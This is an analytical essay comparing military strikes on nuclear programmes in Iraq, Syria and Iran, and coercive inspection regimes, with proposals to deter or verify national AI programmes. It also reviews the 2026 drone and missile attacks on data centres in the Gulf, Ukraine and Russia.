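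### Did the Osirak strike buy time?

Many people think the strike succeeded. Fields reports that Bill Clinton said it had kept Saddam from developing nuclear power. The Wall Street Journal argued in 2011 that without it the United States could never have stood up to Saddam after he invaded Kuwait. Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's version of this view the best argued. Tamsett holds that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium. That switch brought scientific and supply problems that Iraq had not solved by 1991.

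Much depends on how much plutonium Osirak could have made. A bomb needs several kilograms, and even the most sophisticated small design needs about five. Reiter collects these estimates:

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year |
|---|---|
| CIA | about 1 kg |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | about 2 kg |
| French officials | about 4 kg |
| Israeli officials | about 8 kg |
| Tamsett | 25 kg |

The CIA thought that a uranium blanket around the reactor core might raise plutonium output to 10 kg, but that Iraq could hardly install one without the French or the IAEA noticing. The US Congressional Research Service estimated that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb, even if it evaded every inspection.

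The secret route looked more promising. By August 1990, Iraq had one working centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, and plans to build 1,000. Jafar expected them to be ready in 1993 or 1994. According to Reiter, the strike replaced a slow, closely monitored programme with a larger, unmonitored one. He also thinks Iraq would have had no bomb by 1991 even without the attack, because its scientists had not solved several weapon design problems unrelated to the source of the material. So the fact that Iraq had no bomb in 1991 is weak evidence that the strike worked.

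Braut-Hegghammer's view is more mixed and seems fairer. She agrees with Tamsett that the strike pushed Iraq onto a harder and slower technical path, and with Reiter that it made Iraq more determined. By her account, Iraq was close to having a nuclear weapon a decade later. It got no further because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, which planners in 1981 could not have counted on.

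Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* distinguishes the narrow aim of Israel's strike, destroying Iraq's reactor and any weapons work tied to it, from the wider aim of long-term Israeli security. The strike achieved the narrow aim and arguably failed at the wider one. Even people who think it gained valuable time don't claim that inspectors learned more about Iraq's programme afterwards.

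### Syria did not rebuild

Syria is the best case for people who favour strikes. On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor under construction at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. No evidence has emerged that Syria tried to replace it. Ramberg argues that a strike can end a programme if the country lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild, and North Koreans had engineered the Syrian plant.

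Syria had never declared the reactor, so the IAEA lost no access because of the strike, but it didn't gain much either. The Syrian government cleared away the wreckage, put up a new building on the site and insisted that the old one had been an ordinary military building. It let inspectors in once, in June 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium. The government then refused further visits, and the IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. Inspectors did not take samples at three other sites with suspected links to the project until 2024.

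Israel stopped the project, but outsiders spent years trying to work out what it had been. Inspectors need that history because they can't tell whether a state has declared everything after an attack if they don't know what it had before.

### Why Iran put an enrichment plant inside a mountain

Iran's first large enrichment plant, at Natanz, was a secret until an exile group exposed it in 2002. Iran then built a second plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. It told the IAEA about Fordow in September 2009, days before the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed it publicly.

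Iran explained why it had built Fordow in a letter to the IAEA that October. It wrote that threats of military attack had increased, that Natanz was among the targets, and that it wanted a protected plant where enrichment could continue if Natanz was bombed. This is unusually direct evidence that the threat of a strike led a state to bury a facility. But the explanation was also convenient for Iran, which had just had to admit to a secret plant, and American officials replied that Fordow's size did not fit a peaceful programme. Even if Iran was sincere, fear of bombing explains why it built the plant inside a mountain better than why it kept the plant secret, since it could have told the IAEA about a buried plant from the start.

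Iran's plan to move enrichment underground also gave Israel a reason to attack sooner. Raas and Long (2007), in *Osirak Redux*, had already described Iran's nuclear complex as a much harder target than Osirak, with three critical facilities instead of one. Air Force Magazine (2012) reports that as Iran prepared to move enrichment into the mountain, Israel warned that the time for a successful attack was running out. A state may therefore face the greatest risk of attack while it is still hardening its facilities.

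However, inspectors could work at Fordow once Iran had declared it. In November 2024, the IAEA verified that Iran had begun preparations there to stop adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Kıbrıs Manşet's *UAEA, İran'ın Yüzde 60 Zenginleştirilmiş Uranyum Stokunu Artırmama Talebini Kabul Ettiğini Bildirdi*. By then, Iran had not kept its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal for more than three years, and it had still not adequately explained nuclear material that inspectors had found at three undeclared sites. But the IAEA could check the most dangerous material in a plant under a mountain, so hardening alone did not prevent verification.

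### The June 2025 strikes

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day and the visit never took place. The United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) argues that Iran's use of its nuclear capability as leverage provoked the attack Iran hoped to avoid. Such leverage works only if other states know how close a country is to a bomb, and they knew this about Iran largely because inspectors had measured its uranium. Other governments may conclude from this that they should reveal less about their progress, which is what Arnold expects of states under MAIM.

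CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* describes a dispute among analysts over whether the strikes set Iran's programme back by months or years. The answer depends on whether the strikes destroyed the facilities, made the uranium inaccessible or left underground infrastructure intact. Soon after the strikes, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) said that satellite images showed sealed underground entrances at Fordow and Natanz. Carnegie also said that Iran had reportedly moved its most sensitive material beforehand and that surviving bunkers could help the country rebuild. It expected the strikes to do little more than delay the next confrontation unless Iran chose restraint and diplomats restored rigorous inspections.

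BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* is more optimistic. It considers it unlikely that Iran will be able to restart its programme, and cites Iraq and Syria as precedents. Syria supports this view, but Iraq does not, because its nuclear programme continued between the 1981 attack and the 1991 war.

### How the IAEA lost track of the uranium

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by late June 2025 because it feared for their safety, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and the law took effect in early July. It allowed inspections to resume only when Iran's nuclear sites were safe and its Supreme National Security Council agreed.

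Iranian officials also accused the IAEA of leaking sensitive information to Israel. They have not proved it, and Israel had other sources. The BESA Center cites a press report that Israeli operatives were inside Iran months before the war, helping to find missile launchers and track leaders. Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspections doesn't depend on the accusation being true. A government will restrict inspections if it believes they help its attackers, and if it wants to restrict them for other reasons, it can now use the accusation as a plausible excuse.

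Later in 2025, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that inspectors had returned to Iranian facilities that the attacks had not touched (TRT World, *UN nuclear inspectors return to Iran as watchdog urges deeper cooperation*). Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the attackers also hit nuclear sites.

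*Israel and the US strike Iran* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that the two countries were bombing a nuclear programme that the 2025 strikes had already largely neutralized. It describes the new targets as leftover infrastructure, Iran's potential to rebuild and, increasingly, its conventional forces. Iran had not met the IAEA's demands, but an Iranian leader could still reasonably infer that losing most of a nuclear programme doesn't stop the bombing, which makes any later promise not to attack harder to believe.

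By November 2026, the IAEA knew less about Iran's programme than it had before either war:

- It had lost continuity of knowledge of the enriched uranium at the damaged sites for about 18 months, Grossi said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).
- Its last figure for the uranium enriched to 60% was 440.9 kg, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this is an estimate for 13 June 2025, not a current inventory.
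- It still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, reports that diplomats suspect it lies in a tunnel network that the attackers bombed, and that satellites have recorded vehicles moving nearby.

The IAEA said in its 13 November report that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. This is a failure of monitoring and does not show that Iran has diverted any of the material. The IAEA's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years.

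Iran now keeps IAEA inspectors out even of sites that escaped damage. The one recent exception is the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. Inspectors visited it in September. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) describes this as their only visit to Iran since the June 2025 strikes, but this omits the inspections that Grossi, the IAEA's head, announced in 2025.

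Iran says inspections cannot resume until the United States lifts its military threat. Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi says inspectors will not see the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Washington meets Iran's other demands. The threat Iran cites is real, although Iran has an obvious interest in presenting its refusal as self-defence. American aircraft hit a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island as recently as 17 November.

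In October, Grossi said he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites. That counts in favour of the strikes, although it is little evidence about sites the IAEA doesn't know of. Satellite analysts have watched Iran dig a deep complex they call Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, and reported more work there after June 2025. Iran had announced a new hall inside a mountain in 2020, after an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz, so the digging was partly a response to suspected sabotage that came years before the bombing.

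### Would these states have hidden anyway?

The states that are attacked are not a random sample. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They tested whether attacks were more likely when the two states had fought before, when their foreign policies diverged, and when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic.

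Researchers found that states are more likely to attack when they think the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. Hostile autocracies are likely to raise such fears, and they are also the governments most likely to keep their nuclear work secret, whether or not anyone threatens them. Simply comparing states that were attacked with states that were not would therefore overstate how much attacks increase secrecy.

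There are signs that attacks are not the only reason nuclear programmes become secret. Syria hid its reactor from the start, and Iran hid Natanz. Ramberg, citing Braut-Hegghammer's research, notes that even before the strike, a serious weapons effort in Iraq would have needed larger facilities outside the inspectors' reach. Reiter concedes that successful inspections at Osirak might eventually have driven Iraq to a secret programme, though he thinks the attack probably brought it on sooner.

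Comparing each state with itself before and after an attack removes some of this bias. Iraq was equally autocratic in May and September 1981, and the new organization appeared between those dates. The form of the response is also evidence of motive. Blow-away walls and deep rock cover protect against bombs, and a government that only wanted to deceive inspectors would not need them. These choices are better evidence than the governments' statements, if only because they cost so much.

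The cases above also leave out programmes that never began. The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* quotes the strategist Matthew Kroenig, who argues that leaders everywhere must now expect an illegal weapons programme to risk a devastating confrontation with the Pentagon. The article rejects his argument, but these cases can't refute it, because a government that quietly drops a plan out of fear leaves little trace. Reiter draws the opposite lesson in a brief discussed by Duck of Minerva, arguing that states seeking such weapons now routinely disperse and conceal their programmes to protect them from air strikes.

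Statistics are unlikely to settle the matter. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* notes that attacks on nuclear facilities are relatively rare. Studies of their effects, such as Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom*, have only a few peacetime strikes to draw on.

### From uranium to chips

In the 2011 Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the result of a strike depends on how easily the target can rebuild. A state with little nuclear technology may decide that starting again is not worth it. A state that has mastered the whole process can replace what it lost, and the attack gives it a stronger motive to finish. She warned that bombing Iran could speed it towards a weapon. That has not visibly happened, but inspectors cannot rule it out.

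Rebuilding an AI programme depends above all on chips. A handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones, mostly in Taiwan, so a country that imports its chips would struggle to replace a large cluster if suppliers refused to sell. Its position would resemble Syria's. The United States has much better access to suppliers, and China is building up its own chip industry, so the two main rivals would be closer to Iran's position. They could also keep copies of a model's weights in several places, which would make the weights easier to save from a bomb than anything in a nuclear programme.

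Control over suppliers is useful only while suppliers stay alert. In the 1980s, Iraq bought centrifuge technology from West Germany and other sensitive equipment from Japan and Yugoslavia, at a time when its nuclear programme seemed to have been destroyed. Braut-Hegghammer warns that strikes can create this false sense of security. A government that believes its bombing has ended a rival's AI programme might likewise pay less attention to where chips are shipped.

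After an attack, manufacturers' records could make an inventory of AI chips easier to rebuild than Iran's uranium inventory. The IAEA has to rely heavily on Iran's own account of its uranium, whereas companies abroad hold serial numbers and invoices for chips. Those records would give inspectors a starting figure, but they would leave out chips that were smuggled or made domestically, and they would not show where the chips had gone.

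A state also gives up more by hiding chips than by hiding enriched uranium. Uranium enriched to 60% has almost no civilian use and needs no electricity in storage, so Iran loses little by leaving it in a tunnel. Chips earn nothing in storage, and running them takes power and cooling that outsiders may notice. But the commercial value of chips also gives a state good cover, because it can run them in ordinary data centres and sell most of their time to customers.

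None of the three countries had nuclear weapons when they were attacked. The finding that fear of retaliation doesn't deter attackers is therefore little help in predicting whether the United States would bomb a Chinese data centre, or China an American one. Braut-Hegghammer notes that the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme during the Cold War but never did.

Uranium that Iran hid in 2025 will still be usable in a bomb in 2075, whereas chips fall behind newer ones within a few years. If inspectors could control new supplies, chips that they had lost track of would gradually matter less, although better algorithms would let old chips do more. In the meantime, a state might still do a lot with them. Iraq worked in secret for nearly ten years without finishing a bomb, but a frontier training run takes months, and the IAEA has already gone about a year and a half without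 seeing Iran's uranium.

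## Has the threat of force ever opened a programme to inspectors?

Inspectors have lost most of their access to Iran because of bombing, but advocates of MAIM expect the threat of an attack to give inspectors more access. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that can threaten sabotage has the leverage to demand transparency from its rivals, including inspections, so it doesn't have to rely on spies alone to judge whether an attack is justified. They draw a parallel with the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which let its members fly unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over each other's territory. The parallel is weak, because governments negotiated that treaty as the Cold War was ending and nobody had threatened to bomb the countries that stayed out.

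### Is the claim circular?

MIRI objects that the argument is circular. A threat to attack dangerous AI projects works only if the attacker can tell when a rival has started one, and that requires the inspections the threat was supposed to secure. MIRI sees one way out, which is to threaten targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, such as ordinary data centres or assets outside AI, until the rival lets inspectors in. It says this seems unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

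Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, published in AI Frontiers five months later, answers MIRI on whether an intelligence recursion would move too fast for rivals to stop, and on whether sabotage would harm a determined state enough to deter it. It doesn't address the charge of circularity, though parts of the reply are relevant. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a threat can start out vague and become more precise as the rivals talk, and that a state that hardens its project and dismisses demands for transparency confirms its hostile intentions. They argue that governments won't rush into verification without a strong reason, and that the danger of sabotage gives them one.

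Their second point suggests a way around the circle. Anyone can see whether a government has admitted inspectors, so a coercer that doesn't know what the government is hiding can still threaten to attack if it refuses them. However, the threat also endangers a government that obeys the limit but refuses inspectors for another reason, such as fear of spies. The UN Security Council did something similar to Iraq in 1991, so MIRI's way out has a partial precedent.

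### Iraq after the Gulf War

In April 1991, weeks after an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council passed Resolution 687. It banned Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 km. The IAEA would verify the nuclear disarmament, and a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, would verify the rest. As the Arms Control Association explains, Iraq had to prove it had disarmed. It could get sanctions lifted by disarming and might face force if it didn't. The sanctions hurt Iraq because it had imported 70% of its food, medicine and farm chemicals before the war.

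Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, finds that coercion by strong states works only about a third of the time. His chapter on Iraq, *Sanctions with Inspectors*, draws on recordings that Saddam Hussein made of his own meetings. Saddam first ordered his scientists to restart their centrifuge work, but the threat of renewed war changed his mind and he let the inspectors in.

But Saddam also had his officials secretly destroy the banned weapons and many of the records. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil persuaded him to declare only what the UN and the IAEA already knew about. The foreign minister feared that admitting more would give the United States a pretext to attack. At one centrifuge laboratory, workers stripped the building to its frame, removed the topsoil and built a replica with no detectable traces of enriched uranium.

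Iraq therefore could not prove that it had disarmed. Inspectors kept catching it lying about its past programmes, so it was reasonable to suspect that it was also lying about the present. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq's leaders could not get sanctions lifted either by confessing or by continuing to deny.

In August 1995, Kamil defected to Jordan and started talking to UN inspectors. The Iraqis assumed that he would reveal everything he knew. Within two weeks they had locked boxes of documents, computer disks and centrifuge parts in a henhouse on his chicken farm, and hinted that the inspectors should look there. The CIA concluded in 2004 that this was a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, and that major concealment had ended that year. Iraq acted when it did because it no longer believed its secrets were safe. Threats don't explain the timing,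 since international support for sanctions and inspections was already fading that summer.

The confession did Iraq little good. It exposed biological weapons work that the UN had not suspected, and Western governments concluded that the Iraqis were skilled deceivers. UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq had hidden its weapons work, and asked to visit military sites and Saddam's palaces. American officials also withdrew the promised reward, an end to sanctions. In March 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons, and in October 1998 Congress made Saddam's overthrow official policy. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

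Access had been shrinking for some time because Iraq kept renegotiating the rules, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq*. Iraq stopped inspections in August 1998 and all monitoring in October. In mid-November, American and British threats made it promise to cooperate again, but it soon broke the promise. In December the two countries bombed Iraq for four days. Pauly says that Saddam kicked the inspectors out, whereas Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that they were withdrawn immediately before the bombing. Either way, they did not return for almost four years.

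Inspectors had only imperfect access in Iraq over seven years, but a UN panel concluded in March 1999 that they had eliminated the bulk of its banned programmes. The panel still saw critical gaps, especially on biological weapons.

### American spying through UNSCOM

Early in 1999, newspapers revealed that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Saddam's government. At UNSCOM's request, American agencies had installed equipment to intercept coded radio messages between the Iraqi security services, which were hiding the weapons. According to reports summarized in Arms Control Today, the Americans gave UNSCOM the messages about weapons and kept the others. The same services guarded Saddam, and the intercepts reportedly helped the United States choose targets for the December 1998 bombing. The Clinton administration confirmed the interceptions but pointed out that UN resolutions called for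 governments to help UNSCOM with intelligence. It blamed Iraq for having the same organizations protect both its weapons and its leader.

A second operation is harder to defend. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* recounts a Washington Post report that American technicians hid antennas in equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. The antennas picked up messages between Iraqi commanders that had nothing to do with banned weapons. Gellman, who wrote the Post's story, quotes an American official as saying that the agencies did not want to rely on a multinational body for access. The agencies hid the operation from UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekéus, and his successor, Richard Butler. A White House spokesman told CBS News that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but he would not comment on whether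 UNSCOM knew.

Iraq had ended the inspections months before these stories appeared, so they can't have caused that decision, although accusations of American interference were already circulating. The stories did make it harder to send UNSCOM back. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished, and the UN panel advised using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, at the end of 1999. Ekéus, Butler and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all worried that the spying charges would make future agreements harder to verify.

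Concealment can make inspection more dangerous for the state that is hiding something, as the interception of radio messages shows. To find the weapons, UNSCOM had to study Saddam's bodyguards, and what it learned was useful to anyone who wanted to kill him. A government that hid compute inside its intelligence service would face the same problem. Because of the hidden antennas, even a government with nothing to hide would have to wonder what else foreign monitoring devices attached to its data centres were recording.

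### The inspectors' return in 2002

Iraq in 2002 is the closest case to a threat of force opening a programme by itself. Saddam had kept inspectors out for nearly four years despite sanctions. Then George W. Bush's administration threatened to invade, and in November Saddam let in UN inspectors from UNMOVIC. Pauly concedes that his theory doesn't explain this, because Saddam had little reason to think that compliance would protect him. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and provide people to interview. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) suggests that Saddam still had some hope. Russia and France had assured him that they would block any American proposal for UN military action, and he may have expected the Security Council to promise an end to sanctions if inspectors found nothing.

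The inspectors had less than four months before the United States invaded in March 2003, and they dealt mainly with missiles that exceeded the permitted range by 30 km. Bush had told an interviewer in April 2002 that he had decided Saddam had to go. The military build-up also created a deadline, because the Pentagon warned that its troops could not stay at high readiness through the summer heat. A government that mobilizes an army to get inspectors into a country may therefore be unwilling to wait for them to finish.

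### North Korea in 1994

IAEA tests in 1992 suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency asked to examine two waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal. In spring 1994 it unloaded its reactor at Yongbyon in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of past plutonium production. The Clinton administration sought sanctions, prepared to reinforce its troops in South Korea and drew up plans to bomb Yongbyon. In June, former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, where Kim Il Sung agreed to a freeze.

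Under the Agreed Framework that followed in October, North Korea was to receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. IAEA inspectors monitored the frozen sites for eight years. But the deal put off a full investigation of past plutonium production until much of the reactor project was complete, and the project never got that far. It also left inspectors no way to look for secret work elsewhere. In October 2002, the United States accused North Korea of a hidden enrichment programme. The oil deliveries stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December.

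The threat of war probably helped bring about the talks, but North Korea could devastate Seoul with artillery, so it had some reason to doubt that an attack would come. It also got a great deal in return for access. It did so again in 1999, when the United States suspected that an underground site at Kumchang-ri held a new nuclear plant. After negotiations that also brought North Korea more American food aid, an American team inspected the site and found empty tunnels.

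### Iran in 2003

In October 2003, Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and accept the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access to more places. American troops had recently overthrown the governments of two of Iran's neighbours, Afghanistan and Iraq. But Iran was under other pressure. An exile group had exposed its enrichment site at Natanz the year before, the IAEA had set a deadline for answers, and Iran risked referral to the Security Council. The Europeans also offered cooperation on technology.

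American intelligence judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in the autumn of 2003, mainly because of international pressure. This is good evidence that pressure, probably including fear of an invasion, restrained Iran, but the pressure did not make Iran admit to the work. The IAEA did not conclude until 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003. Iran's leaders, like Saddam in 1991, seem to have stopped the forbidden work and hidden that it had existed.

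The wider inspections lasted just over two years. Iran resumed converting uranium in August 2005, after rejecting the Europeans' terms. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2006, when the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council.

### Libya in 2003

On 19 December 2003, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and admit inspectors. American troops had captured Saddam Hussein days earlier, and Vice President Dick Cheney told campaign audiences that Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, had given in after seeing this.

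Pauly's chapter on Libya, *They Will Laugh at Us*, disputes this. Earlier force and threats had made Libya more secretive. It kept its enrichment sites hidden and mobile because of the attack on Osirak. After American aircraft bombed Libya in 1986 and hit one of Qaddafi's homes, the nuclear programme went further underground, and Qaddafi began to say that Arabs needed the bomb to defend themselves. In 2001, according to Libya's foreign minister, Bush sent word that he would personally destroy Libya's weapons if Qaddafi didn't give them up. Within months, Libya paid the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan at least $100 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges.

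Sanctions gave Libya a reason to bargain, since it was producing half as much oil as at its 1970s peak. In 1998, the United States and Britain separated their demands. Libya could end UN sanctions by handing over the suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing, and American sanctions by giving up banned weapons. Secret talks began the next year. Negotiations over weapons followed in March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, but for six months Libya denied having a nuclear programme.

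In October 2003, the CIA and British intelligence seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya. They told the Libyans privately instead of announcing it, and within two weeks Libya allowed a first visit by technical experts. The Libyans still said little about nuclear weapons. In November, the CIA gave them a recording of Khan talking to the head of their programme, and during a second visit the Libyans handed over a warhead design. Qaddafi's son later said keeping the seizure quiet had convinced his father that the two governments were not looking for an excuse to attack.

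Saddam's capture nearly ruined the deal with Libya, because Qaddafi then tried to postpone the announcement. He went ahead after Tony Blair telephoned and promised a positive response. By September 2004, everything Khan had supplied had left Libya.

Pauly may somewhat understate the role of fear. He had few Libyan records, and Qaddafi's son had good reason to say the decision was based on trust. The invasion of Iraq clearly frightened Qaddafi and may have made him more eager to settle. Still, Libya's admissions came soon after private disclosures of evidence, and the most vivid display of American power made Qaddafi hesitate.

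American and British officials also kept the talks secret from Israel, which might have wrecked them by attacking. That secrecy would be hard to repeat under MAIM because there are several possible attackers.

### What other governments learned from Iraq and Libya

In 2011, NATO aircraft intervened in Libya's civil war, and rebels killed Qaddafi. Britain had signed a letter in 2006 promising not to use force against Libya. The United States had given no written guarantee, but Pauly thinks it broke its side of the bargain too. According to press interviews he cites, officials in the White House Situation Room were thinking about a massacre they expected Qaddafi to commit, and nobody debated how turning on him would look to other countries the United States wanted to disarm.

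A new administration might forget a promise an earlier one made, and that may worry a government considering a similar deal more than deliberate betrayal would. In 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry said Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to attack. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, also held Qaddafi up as a warning.

Openness brought Qaddafi several years of trade and normal relations and removed one reason for attacking him, but it did not protect him from an attack for a different reason. A state that opened its data centres would get the same limited protection, because a promise not to bomb compliant AI facilities would not rule out a war over Taiwan or a civil war.

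The lesson of Iraq depends on why the United States invaded. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) describes two schools of thought. One is that the Bush administration mainly feared Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, in which case better proof of disarmament might have prevented the war. The other is that the administration wanted to preserve and extend American dominance, an aim no inspection report could have changed.

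Iraq is also a poor test of early openness, because by the time Saddam stopped hiding things, he had destroyed much of the evidence in his favour and nobody believed him. A state that secretly scrapped an illegal AI cluster to avoid admitting it had existed could face the same problem when inspectors asked where the chips had gone.

### When threats have opened programmes

| Case | Pressures and offers besides the threat of force | Access gained | How long it lasted |
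|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Defeat in war, sanctions, promised sanctions relief | Inspections and later long-term monitoring | About seven years |
| Iraq, 2002 | Existing sanctions | Renewed inspections | Under four months |
| North Korea, 1994 | Threatened sanctions, fuel oil, reactors | Monitoring of the frozen sites | Eight years |
| Iran, 2003 | Exposure of Natanz, risk of referral, European offers | Wider inspections | Just over two years |
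| Libya, 2003 | Sanctions, seized cargo, promise of normal relations | Removal of the nuclear programme | Libya did not rebuild it |

Threats have helped to open programmes, so MIRI's objection goes too far if it means that threats can't secure access for inspectors. But the access usually came after outsiders had learned something important by other means. Iran gave way after an exile group had exposed Natanz, and Libya after spies had intercepted its centrifuges. Iraq's fullest confession followed a defection. These governments tended to admit what they thought others already knew. The coercers needed good intelligence to make their demands effective, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope that threats will make states less dependent on espionage. With AI, satellite images might provide enough evidence to demand access to a large campus, but probably not to dispersed chips.

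The longer openings also depended on rewards the target believed it could get. Iraq stopped cooperating once it decided sanctions would never end, and North Korea expelled inspectors after oil shipments stopped. Iraq's 2002 opening is the exception, and it ended in an invasion.

None of these countries could match the United States militarily, and none had a proven nuclear weapon at the time. When the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of their missiles in the 1980s, each gained the right to inspect the other. A threat of sabotage might persuade a small country with imported chips to open its data centres. But these cases give little reason to expect that China or the United States would admit the other's inspectors under threat without getting the same access in return.

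## What have governments done since data centres came under attack in 2026?

Nuclear programmes are only a stand-in for AI programmes, but direct evidence of how governments protect data centres began to appear in March 2026. By the end of the year, Iran, the United States, Russia and Ukraine had all attacked data centres. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes such physical attacks as unique to that year. Governments have mostly responded with plans to bury data centres, spread them out or put air defences around them, and some companies have moved data abroad. There is much less evidence of anyone hiding a site.

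### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

The first attack came on 1 March, the day after Israel and the United States began bombing Iran. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. It groups them into "availability zones" that are supposed to fail independently. AWS (2026) reported on its public status page that objects struck a data centre in one of the three UAE zones that afternoon and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power, including the backup generators. The next morning, a second UAE zone and one in Bahrain lost power within minutes of each other.

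AWS then confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its buildings in the UAE and that a nearby drone strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

AWS had designed its main storage service to survive the loss of a whole zone. The service survived the first strike but began to fail when the second zone went down. AWS initially expected repairs to take at least a day, but by 30 April it expected them to take several months. On 15 September it gave up on all data that customers had stored only in the first UAE zone or only in Bahrain, where a second zone had gone down in April. Most customers had copied or restored their data elsewhere by then. Having several zones protects customers well against accidents, but Iran could target more than one zone.

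Iran fired missiles at the Bahrain site on 21 July, saying it did so because Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. By early August, CNN had counted at least five data centres hit in the Gulf region, including an Iranian one that the United States attacked in response. CNN seems to be mistaken in dating the first attack on the Bahrain site to 30 April, since AWS posted a notice that day about damage from March and April.

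Iran also named targets in advance. In late March its Revolutionary Guard listed 18 companies, including American technology giants and the Emirati AI company G42, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). CNN describes a list of 29 sites, some belonging to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a very large AI data centre that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI and other American companies.

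### Russian and Ukrainian strikes

Russia hit a series of Ukrainian data centres in September. The Russian technology news site CNews, in *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), lists sites belonging to De Novo, New-Telco, United DC, Vodafone and Omega Telecom, and then a bank's data centre in Kyiv, hit in early October. The Russian defence ministry claims that these sites processed intelligence or carried internet traffic for the Ukrainian armed forces and security services. The ministry has an obvious interest in saying so, though a commercial data centre can easily have military customers.

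Ukraine retaliated in October with drone attacks on three data centres owned by Yandex, the company often called Russia's Google. One was at Sasovo and another was at Vladimir, according to DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*. The third was at Kaluga, which at 63 megawatts is the largest data centre in Russia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Russians had trouble sending emails, making payments and finding their way around cities. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that Yandex later admitted it could not recover 2.84% of its customers' data.

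That month's strikes also affected facilities linked to the internet company VK, the Federal Tax Service and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The six regions hit are all in European Russia, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026). Attacks have continued since, including a Russian drone strike on a data centre in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro on the night of 1–2 December.

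### What did the attackers want?

None of the attackers was enforcing a limit on AI. Iran was retaliating against countries that host American forces, and the UAE could not have avoided the March attacks by training fewer models or admitting inspectors. These cases can therefore show how a government protects compute it intends to keep, but not whether a government that could avoid attack by limiting its compute would choose to hide it instead.

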